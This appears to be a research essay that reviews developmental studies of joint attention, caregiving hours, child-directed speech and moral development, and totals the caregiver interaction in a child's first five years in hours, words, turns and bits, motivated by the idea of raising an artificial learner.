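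Infants lead shared attention about as often as parents do. In the 2013 sessions, the infant looked at the toy first in 46% of the sustained episodes, and the parent joined about a second later. When the parent looked first, the infant joined after about 0.8 seconds. A caregiver of this kind therefore has to notice what the child has just turned to and join in within a second or so, three or four times a minute. A voice or text program has no hands for the learner to follow, and a recording of a parent's hands can't turn to the toy the learner has chosen.

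Children also looked at faces only briefly in a more natural setting than the white room and table, which might have discouraged infants from looking at faces. For *Using Head-Mounted Eye Tracking to Examine Infant Face Looking During Naturalistic Freeplay* (2025), Kaplan, Martinez and Yu observed 35 parents and their children, aged 14 to 31 months, moving freely among 27 toys in a laboratory furnished as an apartment. The parent's face was in the child's view 23% of the time, but children looked at it for only 5% of the session. They looked at toys for 62%, almost the same as at the table. Nearly 40% of their looks at the face began within a quarter of a second of it coming into view, which suggests that the child had turned on purpose to find it. In 73% of cases the parent was looking back, or soon did.

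### Why there is no figure for a whole day

Nearly all these percentages come from sessions of six to ten minutes in which researchers supplied interesting toys and asked the parent to play. Multiplying them by the hours in a day would assume that the parent played with the child all day. Kaplan and colleagues expect that children see and look at faces more at mealtimes, when people sit opposite each other, and see them less when a parent cooks while the child plays nearby.

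Researchers have begun to use the equipment in homes. Bradshaw, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Infant embodied attention in context*, examined whether this was feasible with young infants. Schroer, Peters, Yarbrough and colleagues (2022), in *Visual attention and language exposure during everyday activities*, used wearable trackers at home to study how toddlers learn words. Schroer, Peters and Yu (2024), in *Consistency and Variability in Multimodal Parent–Child Social Interaction*, also used them at home, to study how parents and toddlers coordinate their attention, and noted that little is known about how often such behaviour occurs in toddlers' everyday lives.

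A 2026 paper by Yu and three colleagues in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B* draws on a much larger collection of gaze recordings. These are also of free play, according to *How Children Learn from Everyday Life*, a digest by Pupil Labs, which makes the eye trackers. The recordings confirm that infants follow hands and rarely look at faces. There still seems to be no published estimate of how many minutes of joint attention a child has in an ordinary hour at home. Research on joint attention has no real equivalent of daylong audio recording, partly because toddlers will wear an audio recorder in a vest pocket for 12 hours but often won't tolerate a head-mounted camera for ten minutes.

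### Care time and supervision time in the United States

Time diaries cover the whole day. For the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), interviewers telephoned about 6,100 people during 2025 and asked each to recount the previous day, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m., activity by activity. If someone was doing two things at once, the interviewer recorded the main one. Later in the interview, they asked when the person had a child under 13 in their care while doing something else.

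The survey measures primary and secondary childcare, which correspond closely to care time and supervision time. The match isn't perfect, because the survey's question about secondary care is about responsibility rather than distance. A child playing in the yard while a parent cooks would count. Secondary care also stops when the last child under 13 goes to bed or the adult falls asleep, so it leaves out the night. The diary can still record a parent feeding a baby at 3 a.m., as primary care.

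These are the averages for adults who live with a child under six, in hours per day:

| | Men | Women | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Care time** | 1.70 | 2.82 | 2.30 |
| Physical care, such as feeding and bathing | 0.63 | 1.25 | 0.96 |
| Playing and hobbies | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Reading | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Talking | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| **Supervision time** | 4.33 | 6.06 | 5.26 |

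Women were in charge of a child for almost nine waking hours a day, but care was their main activity for less than a third of that time. Adults averaged 2.4 hours of care and 4.2 hours of supervision on weekdays, compared with 2.0 hours of care and 7.7 hours of supervision on weekends and holidays.

In the table, talking takes up only about two and a half minutes a day, but the random clips that Bunce and colleagues coded suggest that small children hear about 44 minutes of speech addressed to them in a 12-hour day. The samples differ and some of that speech comes from other children, but the gap is too large for this to explain. It probably arises because people talk to children while doing other things, and a diary that records only the main activity counts that time as bathing, cooking or driving.

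Much of that talk will fall in supervision time. Adults with a child under six spent 0.7 hours a day eating with a child in their care and another 1.9 hours on leisure, which includes watching television and socialising. The survey counts a family dinner as eating, and therefore as supervision, even if everyone at the table talks to the two-year-old. Cutting supervision hours from a planned upbringing would therefore remove some of the interaction too. Children also learn from watching adults do their own tasks.

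Active care time drops much faster than supervision time as children grow. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Average hours per day parents spent caring for and helping household children*, which covers only parents, care time falls by about half, from 2.12 hours a day with a child under six to 1.07 when the youngest is between 6 and 12. Between the same two stages, adults' supervision time falls only from 5.3 hours a day to 4.9.

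#### From hours per adult to hours per child

All these figures are hours given by an average adult, which can differ from the hours a child receives. The averages include adults in the household who did no childcare on the day recorded. Two parents who bathe a baby together for half an hour report an hour between them, while a parent who reads to three children at once reports the time only once. The figures leave out time the child spends with nursery staff or with grandparents who live elsewhere.

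In a home with one man, one woman and one small child, adults who match the averages would still give the child roughly 2.8 hours of care a day between them if the man's care always overlapped with the woman's, and 4.5 hours if it never did. Children in nursery or with siblings could receive more or less than this range. The 2025 data also lack diaries for six weeks in the autumn because a government shutdown stopped the interviews, though the Bureau notes that time use has historically varied little by season.

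The diaries also show that the laboratory figures are a poor guide to how much joint attention a day contains. In the 2016 experiment, joint attention took up 34% of the time. At that rate, a 12-hour day would contain about four hours of it. If the rate applied only to the 34 minutes a day that an average adult spends playing with a small child, the total would be about 12 minutes per adult. A particular child's total could be almost anywhere between the two, since adults and children also attend to things together during meals, baths and reading.

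### Nine hours a day among the Mbendjele BaYaka

American homes are a narrow basis for judging what a childhood contains. The highest well-documented figures for care come from hunter-gatherers, whose way of life is closer to that in which humans evolved. Chaudhary, Salali and Swanepoel (2024), in *Sensitive responsiveness and multiple caregiving networks among Mbendjele BaYaka hunter-gatherers*, observed 18 children under five in the Republic of the Congo. An observer followed each child for 12 hours of daylight and, according to a team member in the magazine SAPIENS, noted the child's interactions with caregivers every 30 seconds.

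According to the University of Cambridge's announcement of the study, *Hunter-gatherer approach to childcare*, infants received about nine hours of close attention and contact a day, often from ten or more people. The results by age in Simply Psychology's summary of the paper show that the nine-hour figure applies only to the youngest children.

| In 12 daylight hours | Under 18 months | 18 months to 4 years |
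|---|---|---|
| Physical contact | 9.2 hours | 7 hours |
| Close care, such as holding, bathing and affection | 8.8 hours | 3.9 hours |
| Time alone | 15 minutes | 36 minutes |

Caregivers responded to 99% of crying bouts, usually within 25 seconds, by comforting or feeding the child and never by scolding. People other than the mother provided 40% to 50% of the care. Fathers provided only a small part of that share.

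The large number of caregivers can also be misleading. An average of seven or eight people besides the mother held or cared for each child, but one of them typically provided more than half of this additional care and a second about a quarter. For an infant with 8.8 hours of close care, that means roughly five hours from the mother, two from one other person, one from another, and less than an hour from everyone else combined. Counts of ten or more may include people who were merely nearby. In the SAPIENS account, the average child had 14 people within arm's reach over a day. Chaudhary and colleagues, in related work on the BaYaka and on the Agta of the Philippines, used wearable sensors to record who was close to whom. Such sensors could measure closeness as LENA measures speech, with a similar weakness, because they don't show whether a nearby person is paying the child any attention.

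Comparing the BaYaka figure of nine hours with the American woman's 2.8 exaggerates the difference, because the BaYaka figure includes care a child receives from everyone and the American figure covers only what one adult gives. The counting rules also differ. If a BaYaka woman holds a baby while she works, the observer records close care. An American mother who cooks with a baby in a carrier will probably report cooking, and the survey will count the baby as under supervision. For children over 18 months, the BaYaka figure of 3.9 hours falls within the rough American range of 2.8 to 4.5. The big difference is in infancy, and much of it comes from carrying.

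Eighteen children is a small sample, especially when split by age, and the observers recorded nothing at night. The study also didn't measure how the children turned out. The researchers suggest that children may have evolved to expect this level of care, but Chaudhary warns that much of human psychology evolved to be flexible and that people still debate how far that flexibility extends to child-rearing. Nine hours is therefore a well-observed example of what one community provides for its babies, and there is no good reason to treat it as a minimum.

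### Touch and company as children grow

Other hunter-gatherer groups also keep their infants close. According to a University of Cambridge article on an earlier review by Chaudhary and Swanepoel, !Kung infants of 10 to 20 weeks in Botswana were in physical contact with someone for about 90% of daylight hours. By the age of 18 weeks, Efe infants in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had 14 caregivers a day besides their parents and were passed from one person to another eight times an hour. British rules allow one nursery worker for every three children under two. If that worker attended to only one child at a time, the three children could each get an average of at most three hours of care in a nine-hour day.

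*Reframing Mother–Child Closeness and Cooperative Caregiving* (Tanaka, Jang and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful comparison so far. Observers used the same method to study all 40 children under five in two villages, one of !Xun people in Namibia and one of Baka people in Cameroon. Over 504 daytime hours, they recorded whether certain things happened in each 30-second interval.

| Share of intervals | !Xun, under 30 months | !Xun, 30–59 months | Baka, under 30 months | Baka, 30–59 months |
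|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother holding the child | 27% | 1% | 28% | 4% |
| Someone else holding the child | 15% | 1% | 24% | 5% |

If the two rows never overlapped, someone was holding the younger children in 42% of intervals among the !Xun and 52% among the Baka, so these are upper limits. The method counts a whole interval even if the holding lasted only a moment. BaYaka infants spent much more of the day in contact (77%), but contact is a broader category than holding, and the !Xun and Baka averages include two-year-olds. As with joint attention, part of the difference between studies may come from the definition.

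Holding had almost ended by 30 months, and the company of other children had begun to replace it. From that age until their fifth birthday, !Xun children spent 61% of intervals, and Baka children 41%, in mixed-age groups of children and adolescents with no adult taking part. Unmarried young people also did most of the holding not done by mothers, especially among the !Xun. A developer who planned only for adult caregivers would leave out much of a four-year-old's social life in these villages. Adult time diaries like the American survey's cannot record this time with other children.

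## Which parts of the interaction matter, and how little is enough

A developer paying for an upbringing will want to leave out the parts that contribute nothing to the result. Nobody can test this by removing parts of a childhood one at a time, but children in some communities get far less of certain parts than children elsewhere do. Their development gives a first idea of how much a developer could cut.

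### Children whom adults seldom address

*A systematic review suggests marked differences in the prevalence of infant-directed vocalization* (Cristia, 2022) covers 29 reports on how often people vocalise to infants aged up to two, with 1,314 infants in total. Each report drew on at least half an hour of systematic observation in the infant's ordinary surroundings. Outside North America, a median of 12.6% of observations in cities included someone vocalising to the infant, compared with 3.6% in farming and foraging communities. In the United States, the figures were 16.4% for well-off homes and 15.1% for poor ones. The gap between cities and farming or foraging communities is therefore much larger than the American class gap that Hart and Risley made famous. Cristia cautions that the published studies are a biased sample of the world's populations.

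The lowest estimate for the Tsimane' is half a minute of child-directed speech an hour, which would come to about six minutes in a 12-hour day. The equivalent for the five groups that Bunce and colleagues sampled is about 44 minutes. Bunce and colleagues also cite a nearly tenfold difference between Chicago and a Yucatec Mayan community in Mexico in the share of speech addressed to children under three. Parents' beliefs about babies don't predict these amounts well. Ethnographers describe Rossel Island adults as child-centred in how they talk to infants and Tseltal adults as the opposite, yet children in both places hear similarly little speech addressed to them.

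Tseltal and Rossel children nevertheless reach language milestones at roughly the same rate as children whose parents talk to them a great deal. This is fairly good evidence that a child can start talking on schedule with much less directed speech than is usual in American cities. But milestones are a coarse measure, and vocabulary may be more sensitive to the amount of directed speech. The evidence also doesn't show that the amount Tsimane' children hear would be enough, because it comes from Tseltal and Rossel children.

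The figures for adult speech leave out much of what these children experience. In studies of rural communities, siblings, cousins and other children often provide much of the directed speech, and the child can overhear and watch nearly everything that goes on. A developer who supplied only six minutes of directed speech a day would give the learner much less than any of these children had.

It isn't clear how far other sources of speech make up for adults saying little to a child. Coffey and Snedeker (2025), in *How strong is the relationship between caregiver speech and language development*, found only three studies of overheard speech and two of siblings' speech that met their criteria. None of the five showed a link with children's language, but they all come from urban societies, where a child has less need to learn by listening in.

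### How strongly talk predicts language

Within a community, children whose caregivers talk to them more tend to have better language. Coffey and Snedeker pooled 323 correlations from 71 studies with 4,760 participants. In each study, researchers recorded caregivers talking to children, often for less than half an hour, and compared the speech with the children's vocabulary or general language ability.

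The overall correlation was 0.24. Its square, about 6%, is the share of the variation in children's language that goes with variation in caregivers' speech. If a caregiver talks a standard deviation more than average, we would expect the child to score about a quarter of a standard deviation above average, or between three and four points on a test scaled like an IQ test. In Hart and Risley's data the share was 53%, and Coffey and Snedeker show that the study's small sample can't explain such a large difference from the other results. One likely reason is that Hart and Risley deliberately recruited families from the extremes of American society, who differ in many ways besides how much they talk.

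The researchers compared four measures of caregivers' speech: the number of utterances, total words, and *different* words, and the average length of an utterance. The correlations ranged from 0.19 for utterances to 0.27 for different words, but the differences were not statistically significant. It is hard to test the argument, made by many psychologists, that the quality of speech matters more than the quantity, because people who say more also use more different words. In the nine studies with the necessary data, the median correlation between total words and different words was 0.88.

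The number of different words parents used predicted language better for older children than for younger ones. Coffey and Snedeker suggest that a toddler's first words are so common that any parent uses them, while later words are rarer, so a child benefits from a parent who uses more of them. If so, a developer could start with a small vocabulary but would need to expand it as the learner progressed. Studies with longer recordings found stronger correlations for utterance length, but not for the other measures. The correlations didn't reliably depend on the family's income, the country, or whether the parent was playing with the child or going about the day.

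Coffey and Snedeker also checked whether extra speech stops helping above some level, as it should if children can only learn so much in a day. Correlations would then be weaker in samples where children hear more. They found no such pattern, although the average number of words a minute ranged from about 6 to 108 across studies. However, all the samples came from urban societies that value schooling, and an average taken during a play session is a poor measure of how much a child hears in a day.

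#### The ten-year follow-up and the 40-turn benchmark

LENA, the maker of the recorder, does report a saturation point. Its evidence begins with *Language Experience in the Second Year of Life and Language Outcomes*, for which Gilkerson, Richards and colleagues went back to the Denver families about ten years after the original recordings. A psychologist tested 146 of the children, then aged 9 to 14, without knowing how much talk the recordings contained.

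Across all 146 children, the number of conversational turns in early childhood correlated at 0.21 to 0.27 with later verbal scores, but its correlation with IQ was not statistically significant. For the 44 children recorded at 18 to 24 months, turns correlated at 0.44 with IQ and 0.57 with verbal comprehension. After the researchers adjusted for the mother's education, turns still accounted for 14% to 27% of the variation in this group's scores, and adult words predicted much less. Turns had essentially no relationship with the scores of children recorded at earlier or later ages.

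This could mean that conversation matters most in the second half of the second year, as Gilkerson and colleagues suggest. But each age group contained different children, the age divisions were exploratory, and a correlation from 44 children is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the IQ result runs from 0.16 to 0.65, which overlaps with the interval for the older group. This evidence is too weak to justify concentrating an upbringing in a six-month window.

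LENA's *New Report Tells Parents and Early Childhood Teachers* (2021) announced a benchmark of 40 turns an hour. LENA reported that, up to that level, every two additional turns an hour were associated with one more IQ point in middle school, and that the potential benefit began to level off above it. In the follow-up, children recorded before 18 months averaged about 24 turns an hour, those recorded at 18 to 24 months about 37, and those recorded after 24 months about 46.

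The announcement draws on recordings of more than 10,000 children, but the only study it mentions that followed children to adolescence is the Denver one, so the plateau probably rests on the same few dozen children. LENA also sells the recorders and runs programmes to increase turns, and three of the follow-up's six researchers worked there. The result may still be right, but a developer shouldn't treat 40 turns an hour as an established dose.

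#### Genes, talkative children and trials

As in the 1,001-child study, shared genes or talkative children could explain part of these correlations, since most of the children lived with their biological parents. Coffey and Snedeker add that talkative parents may also be more attentive in general or own more educational materials.

Researchers can rule out the genetic explanation by studying adopted children, or speech from unrelated adults. Coffey and Snedeker list four such studies that found a link between the speech children hear and the children's own language, and one that gives reason for doubt. That is too few studies to show whether the link is weaker when the adult and child don't share genes.

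Children's own talkativeness could have a large effect on the results. In the follow-up, the children recorded at 18 to 24 months had vocabularies ranging from 1 to 470 words, according to their parents. A toddler with 400 words gives adults far more to respond to than a toddler with ten, and will probably do better on a vocabulary test at age 12 whatever the adults do. Turn counts are particularly prone to this problem because the child supplies half of every turn. Gilkerson and colleagues acknowledge that turns may partly reflect how talkative or advanced the child already was.

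Trials avoid these problems by changing the parents' behaviour and then measuring the children. Coffey and Snedeker cite several randomised trials in which programmes got parents to talk more and often also improved their children's language. I think this is the best evidence that some of the correlation is causal, but it doesn't show how little talk is enough. The programmes probably also make parents more attentive.

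### Watching and interacting

Byrnes suspects that children learn more from watching people than from interacting with them, and cites the anthropologist David Lancy in support. Lancy concludes in *The Anthropology of Childhood* that deliberate teaching is rare in most societies, and that adults who do teach are usually trying to manage a child's behaviour rather than pass on survival skills. Watching can be quite active, since the learner chooses what to attend to, guesses what the person will do next and tries it out later. If Byrnes is right, recordings could supply most of an upbringing, and a fast learner could play them at many times normal speed.

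Lancy's evidence suggests only that children can manage without lessons. A village child who learns to cook by watching an aunt has also been carried, fed and comforted by her. A child who only watched, and whom nobody ever answered, would have a very different upbringing.

#### Mandarin in person and on a screen

The best-known evidence that interaction matters is an experiment on speech sounds. Between 6 and 12 months, infants become much worse at telling apart sounds that their own language doesn't distinguish. *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy* (Kuhl, Tsao and Liu, 2003) tested whether a little exposure to Mandarin could reverse this decline in American nine-month-olds. The infants attended twelve 25-minute sessions over four weeks, in groups of one to three. A Mandarin speaker sat about a metre away, read to them for ten minutes and played with toys for fifteen, often making eye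 contact and using their names. A control group had similar sessions in English.

The researchers then played each infant a repeating Mandarin syllable that sometimes changed to a similar one. Infants who turned towards the sound when it changed saw a mechanical toy. The ten infants who completed the Mandarin sessions scored 65.7%, and the eleven controls scored 56.7%, where guessing would give 50%. The Mandarin group did about as well as infants in Taiwan who had heard the language all their lives. However, a comparison with only ten infants could easily miss a moderate difference.

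Another 32 infants received the same amount of the same material from the same speakers on DVD, half with pictures and half with sound only. They showed no sign of learning. The live sessions totaled five hours, about as much directed speech as a child would hear in a week at 44 minutes a day, and that was enough for this narrow skill.

Recordings have worked for other kinds of early learning. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* describes an experiment in which 8- to 10-month-olds regained the ability to tell apart faces of another race after watching videos daily for three weeks. In another, 12-month-olds became sensitive again to foreign musical rhythms after hearing them on a CD at home while their parents went about their usual routines.

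Young children can learn from video, but they learn less from it than from a live person. *Learning from video* (Strouse and Samson, 2021) combined 122 results from 59 reports on children up to the age of six and found a gap of about half a standard deviation. The gap shrank with age, and publication bias may have made it look larger than it is. A later meta-analysis of 63 studies, which EdCentral summarises, found that children with an average age of just over three learned some vocabulary from screens without help from anyone else.

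#### What a live person adds

The speaker in Kuhl's live sessions differed from the one on the DVD in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered. *Do the Eyes Have It*, a review of research on eye gaze and infant language, gives two explanations, which could both be true. Infants may be more alert when someone is with them, or a live person may give better clues to what the words refer to, for example by looking at the right toy.

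A follow-up by Lytle, Garcia-Sierra and Kuhl supports the first explanation. According to UConn Today's *Infants Are More Likely to Learn When With a Peer* (2018), infants who watched foreign-language videos alongside another infant showed more mature brain responses to the sounds than infants who watched alone. The other infant couldn't teach them the language, and the researchers think having company made the learners more alert.

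Separate evidence suggests that the timing of a response matters. *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* describes an experiment with nine-month-olds and their mothers. Some mothers responded to their infant's babbling as it happened, with either a vowel or a word. Other infants heard recordings of their mother's responses that weren't timed to their babbling. Only the infants who got timely responses began to use the sound patterns of their mother's speech. Both groups heard their mothers, so the amount of speech alone can't explain the result.

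However, responsiveness doesn't seem to make up for the screen. *Let's Chat* separately varied whether a speaker was on video or in the room and whether the speaker responded to the toddler. A responsive speaker on video, as in a video call, was not enough for toddlers to learn a new word. Similarly, Strouse and Samson found no difference between live and prerecorded video. These findings are evidence against any plan that assumes a responsive face on a screen will do whatever a parent does, at least with human toddlers.

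If a live person helps mainly by keeping an infant alert, an artificial learner might not need one. A developer could make it pay attention in some other way, and recordings might then teach it nearly as well as a person would. But if the learner needs responses to its own behaviour, recordings cannot provide them. The babbling experiment suggests that at least some learning depends on such responses.

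#### What children get from watching

Children do learn from interactions that don't include them. In *Direct and Observed Joint Attention Modulate 9-Month-Old Infants’ Object Encoding*, infants in urban Germany showed a memory effect for objects they had only watched other people attend to together. But at first, children learn less reliably by watching. *Why Do Child-Directed Interactions Support Imitative Learning in Young Children* discusses why 18-month-olds imitate an action more reliably when the adult addresses them than when they just observe it. One possibility is that the adult directs the child's attention to the parts that matter, and that by age two children can do this for themselves.

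Victoria Leong, who worked on a July 2026 study of infant learning, thinks social cues do more than this. In the University of Cambridge's announcement of the study, *Eye contact helps infants tune in to speakers' brainwaves and learn language*, she says eye contact and the child's name also "activate the learning process".

Infants do much of their watching at home while a parent is doing chores. Kaplan, Monroy and Yu (2026) used head-mounted eye trackers to record this in a laboratory that resembled a home. Infants sat in a highchair across from a parent who was making peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. According to Pupil Labs, the infants were 12 to 25 months old and could see colourful toys and decorations.

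The infants watched their parent's actions for 40% of the session, about as much as they looked at the objects they were handling themselves. They looked more at actions with a visible result, such as spreading jelly, than at actions that only moved something. They paid more attention when the parent looked at them and talked to them.

This partly supports Byrnes by showing that toddlers take an interest in work that isn't for their benefit. But the researchers measured where the infants looked, not whether they learned anything about making sandwiches. The parent was also directly in front of the infants and kept drawing them in, so the study didn't test watching alone.

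### Kindness and conscience

Nearly all of this evidence is about language, but the purpose of raising an artificial learner is to give it good values. No study has established how many hours of care or conversational turns a child needs to become kind or honest. A developer who relied on the language results would have to assume that moral learning depends on the same parts of the interaction, in similar amounts, and there is little reason to be confident of that.

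Some long-term studies do link care to social behaviour. The psychologist Grazyna Kochanska found that toddlers who had warm, mutually responsive relationships with their mothers later showed more signs of conscience, such as keeping to rules when nobody was watching. Her finding concerns the quality of the relationship rather than the number of hours, and shared genes could again explain part of it. A large American study by the National Institute of Child Health and Human Development counted hours. Children who had spent more time in the care of people other than their mothers had slightly more behaviour problems in kindergarten. But time with a nursery worker is also care, so the result is weak evidence of how much care a child needs in total.

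#### What twin studies measure

Twin studies seem to suggest that upbringing has little effect. They compare identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If the twins in both kinds of pair grow up in equally similar conditions, a simple formula estimates how much of the variation in a trait comes from the environment that siblings share, including their parents' general way of raising them:

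> shared environment = 2 × (correlation between fraternal twins) − (correlation between identical twins)

Ariel Knafo and Robert Plomin (2006) applied a more elaborate version of this method to 9,319 pairs of twins, using parents' ratings of how helpful and considerate the children were. At age two, the shared environment accounted for 47% of the variation in these ratings and genes for 32%. By seven, these shares were 3% and 61%. In the simple formula, the figures at seven correspond to correlations of about 0.64 for identical twins and 0.335 for fraternal twins. Teachers' ratings at seven gave broadly the same result.

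Children may still need an upbringing to become considerate. A twin study explains differences between the children in its sample, so it can't detect the effect of anything they all received. Coffey and Snedeker mention that toddlers say "dog" in English-speaking families and "chien" in French-speaking ones. The difference comes entirely from upbringing, but a twin study of only French-speaking families would attribute none of the variation to it. Similarly, if nearly all the families in Knafo and Plomin's study gave their children enough care to become considerate, care would account for little of the variation there.

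The categories also don't correspond neatly to nature and nurture. If a naturally affectionate child gets more affection from adults and becomes kinder as a result, the method counts the effect as genetic. If parents treat two siblings differently, the effects go into the remaining category, the environment that siblings don't share, which also includes measurement error. The shared environment can matter more in harsher conditions. Coffey and Snedeker cite research by Eric Turkheimer and colleagues in which environmental differences explained more of the variation in development among children from poorer homes.

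The clearest evidence that care matters comes from severe deprivation. In Bucharest, researchers randomly assigned 136 young children from Romanian institutions either to foster families or to the usual care. Kathryn Humphreys and colleagues (2015) reported that by about age 12, boys assigned to foster care had fewer callous and unemotional traits, such as a lack of guilt or concern for others, than boys assigned to the usual care. They found no such difference among girls. Foster care changed many things at once, including how many adults looked after a child and how long they stayed, so the trial can't show which changes helped the boys. The amount of care a child needs for normal moral development could lie anywhere between what those institutions provided and what an ordinary family provides.

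## Adding up one childhood in hours, words, turns and bits

Multiplying the measured rates by the length of a childhood gives a rough estimate of how much caregiver interaction it contains. The estimate assumes that the child's day lasts 12 hours, that every day of the year is alike, and that the rates hold until the fifth birthday. The last assumption is the weakest, because most of the recordings stop at age three or four.

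### Speech to the child

In the random clips that Bunce and colleagues coded, children under three heard an average of 3.66 minutes an hour of speech meant only for them. Over a year, that makes:

> 3.66 minutes × 12 hours × 365 days ÷ 60 = 267 hours

Five years at this rate come to about 1,340 hours. The first 800 fall within the ages the study covered, and the other 540 are right only if three- and four-year-olds hear as much as toddlers do. The rate showed no sign of changing with age up to three, which is some reason to extend it. But speech from other children grew with age relative to speech from women, so the mix of speakers probably changes even if the total holds steady. A few children who heard a great deal raise the average. The median was 3.24 minutes an hour, or about 1,180 hours in five years.

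At the low end, Tsimane' children in Bolivia are estimated to be spoken to for half a minute an hour, which adds up to about 180 hours over five years. At the high end, the child who was spoken to most, out of 69, averaged 10.12 minutes an hour, which adds up to about 3,700 hours, or two hours every day. That average comes from less than an hour of audio, so probably few children are spoken to that much for five years.

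Children could also hear an average of 10.08 minutes an hour of speech addressed to adults. That also comes to about 3,700 hours in five years, though the total may be too high, since this kind of speech seemed to decline as children grew.

### Words and turns

In the Denver recordings, adults spoke about 12,600 words in 12 hours near a child who was past the first few months. At that rate, five years would contain about 23 million words, including what the adults said to each other. That is within the range of 10 million to 100 million words that *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) gives for children's early development. The paper puts the training text of large language models at one to ten trillion words, roughly 40,000 to 400,000 times the five-year Denver total.

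The hours and the words don't fit together well, however. Speech to the child and speech to adults add up to 13.74 minutes an hour, or 165 minutes a day. Spreading 12,600 words over that time gives a rate of 76 words a minute. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives 160 words a minute as a comfortable speed for a narrated presentation. Part of the gap must come from the samples, because Bunce and colleagues included speech by children and places where many more people are present than in a typical Denver home. LENA also leaves overlapping speech out of its word count. Even so, the 23 million words may be well below the true figure, and multiplying the hours by a normal speaking rate won't reproduce them.

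The calculation for conversational turns is different because the daily number rises with age. Adding up the Denver averages month by month, with about 30.4 days to a month, gives roughly 640,000 turns in the first four years. The recordings began at two months, so this total uses the two-month average for the earlier weeks too. Adding a fifth year at the fourth year's average of about 510 turns a day brings the total to about 820,000.

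The low and high cases also come from Denver families. A family one standard deviation from the average differed from it by about a third in adult words and, after adjusting for the child's age, by a little over 40% in turns. These ranges are much narrower than the one for speech to the child because they reflect ordinary differences between homes in one American city.

### Care and supervision

Someone has to be responsible for a small child all day, which at 12 hours a day comes to 21,900 hours over five years. These hours divide into care time and supervision time.

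The American time diaries suggest that an only child living with one man and one woman gets between 2.8 and 4.5 hours of care a day, depending on how much the adults' care overlaps. Over five years, that comes to about 5,100 hours if the man's care always coincides with the woman's, and 6,700 if half of it does. The BaYaka rates of 8.8 hours a day up to 18 months and 3.9 hours afterwards give 9,800 hours, nearly half of them in the first 18 months.

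The rest of the 21,900 waking hours is supervision, about 15,200 hours in the middle case. More care means less supervision, so the low case for one goes with the high case for the other. The average American woman with a child under six at home is in charge for almost nine waking hours a day, or about 16,200 hours in five years. Other people would have to cover the remaining 5,700. Nights add another 21,900 hours, which count as neither care nor supervision, although an adult still has to be there and normally sleeps nearby.

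| First five years | Low | Middle | High | Ages measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child-directed speech | 180 hours | 1,340 hours | 3,700 hours | Up to 3 |
| Adult words, including overheard speech | 15 million | 23 million | 31 million | Up to 4 |
| Conversational turns | 470,000 | 820,000 | 1.2 million | Up to 4 |
| Care time | 5,100 hours | 6,700 hours | 9,800 hours | Up to 5 or 6 |
| Supervision time | 12,100 hours | 15,200 hours | 16,800 hours | Calculated from the other two |
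| Care and supervision together | 21,900 hours | 21,900 hours | 21,900 hours | Assumed |

Each column combines figures from different children. The low figure for speech, for instance, comes from Bolivia, and the low figure for words comes from Denver. The hours of speech are also part of the hours of care and supervision, so adding them would count the same time twice.

Joint attention is missing because its plausible range, from 12 minutes to four hours a day, is too wide for a middle case. Over five years, that would total between 350 and 7,400 hours, using the unrounded laboratory rate.

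### Which assumption matters most

The hourly rate affects the total for child-directed speech far more than anything else does, raising it about twentyfold from the low case to the high case. Setting the day to 11 or 14 hours changes the middle figure only to 1,220 or 1,560. Halving or doubling the rate after the third birthday changes it to 1,070 or 1,870.

Better recordings would narrow some of this range, especially at the top. But the low end reflects a real difference between communities, which more data won't remove, so a developer has to decide which childhood to copy. The choice of what to count matters nearly as much, since care and supervision together take 16 times as many hours as speech to the child. Someone who claims to have given a learner "five years of human interaction" could mean 1,340 hours of speech or 21,900 hours of care and supervision.

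### Converting speech to bits

Speech, text and vision can all be measured in bits. Estimates for speech usually start from the rate of 39 bits a second that Christophe Coupé and colleagues published in 2019. They recorded ten native speakers of each of 17 languages reading 15 short texts aloud, according to *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, an announcement by CNRS, the French national research organisation. They multiplied the number of syllables a second by the average information in a syllable, which they estimated from how hard it was to predict from the syllable before. Languages with less information per syllable were spoken faster, so the information rate was nearly the same in all 17.

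At that rate, the middle case for child-directed speech comes to:

> 1,340 hours × 3,600 seconds × 39 bits ≈ 188 million bits, or about 23 megabytes

A listener who follows a conversation can use much more than the previous syllable to guess what comes next. Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, used a language model to measure how predictable each word is in recorded English conversations, given up to 128 tokens of earlier talk. The information in a word *w* after a context *C* is:

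> information = −log₂ p(*w* | *C*)

A word with a one-in-two chance of coming next carries one bit, and a word with a one-in-1,024 chance carries ten. "Protein" is a rare word, but it is much less surprising at the end of a sentence about eating more fish for health, so it carries fewer bits there. Across nearly 55,000 stretches of 12 words, the average was about 4 bits a word and 13 bits a second, a third of the older rate. Zheng and Meister also get 13 bits a second from a cruder calculation that assumes 160 words a minute, five characters a word and one bit a character. At that rate, the middle case shrinks from 23 megabytes to about 8.

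Neither rate comes from speech to children, which is usually slower and more repetitive than speech between adults and so might carry less information. But the amount of information also depends on what the listener expects, and a baby who doesn't know English can predict almost none of a sentence that an adult finds obvious. By this formula, the same words carry more bits for the baby, although the baby can use very few of those bits. The two published rates are best treated as a rough guide to scale. Combined with the low and high cases for hours, they give a range of 1 to 65 megabytes.

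#### What a speaker keeps

In *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) estimated how much an adult knows about English. For each part of the language, they compared a learner's uncertainty before and after learning it.

| What the speaker has learned | Best guess, in bits |
|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 750 |
| The sound sequences of words | 400,000 |
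| Word meanings | 12,000,000 |
| How common each word is | 80,000 |
| Syntax | 697 |

The total is about 12.5 million bits, or 1,900 a day for 18 years. Nearly all of it is word meaning, which is estimated using a strong simplification. Mollica and Piantadosi treat each of 40,000 words and idioms as a region in a space of 300 dimensions, and allow one bit per dimension. With 500 dimensions and two bits per dimension, word meanings alone would take 40 million bits. If children were born with all the concepts and only had to match them to words, about 550,000 bits would be enough. The range for the whole language is 0.8 million to 40.8 million bits.

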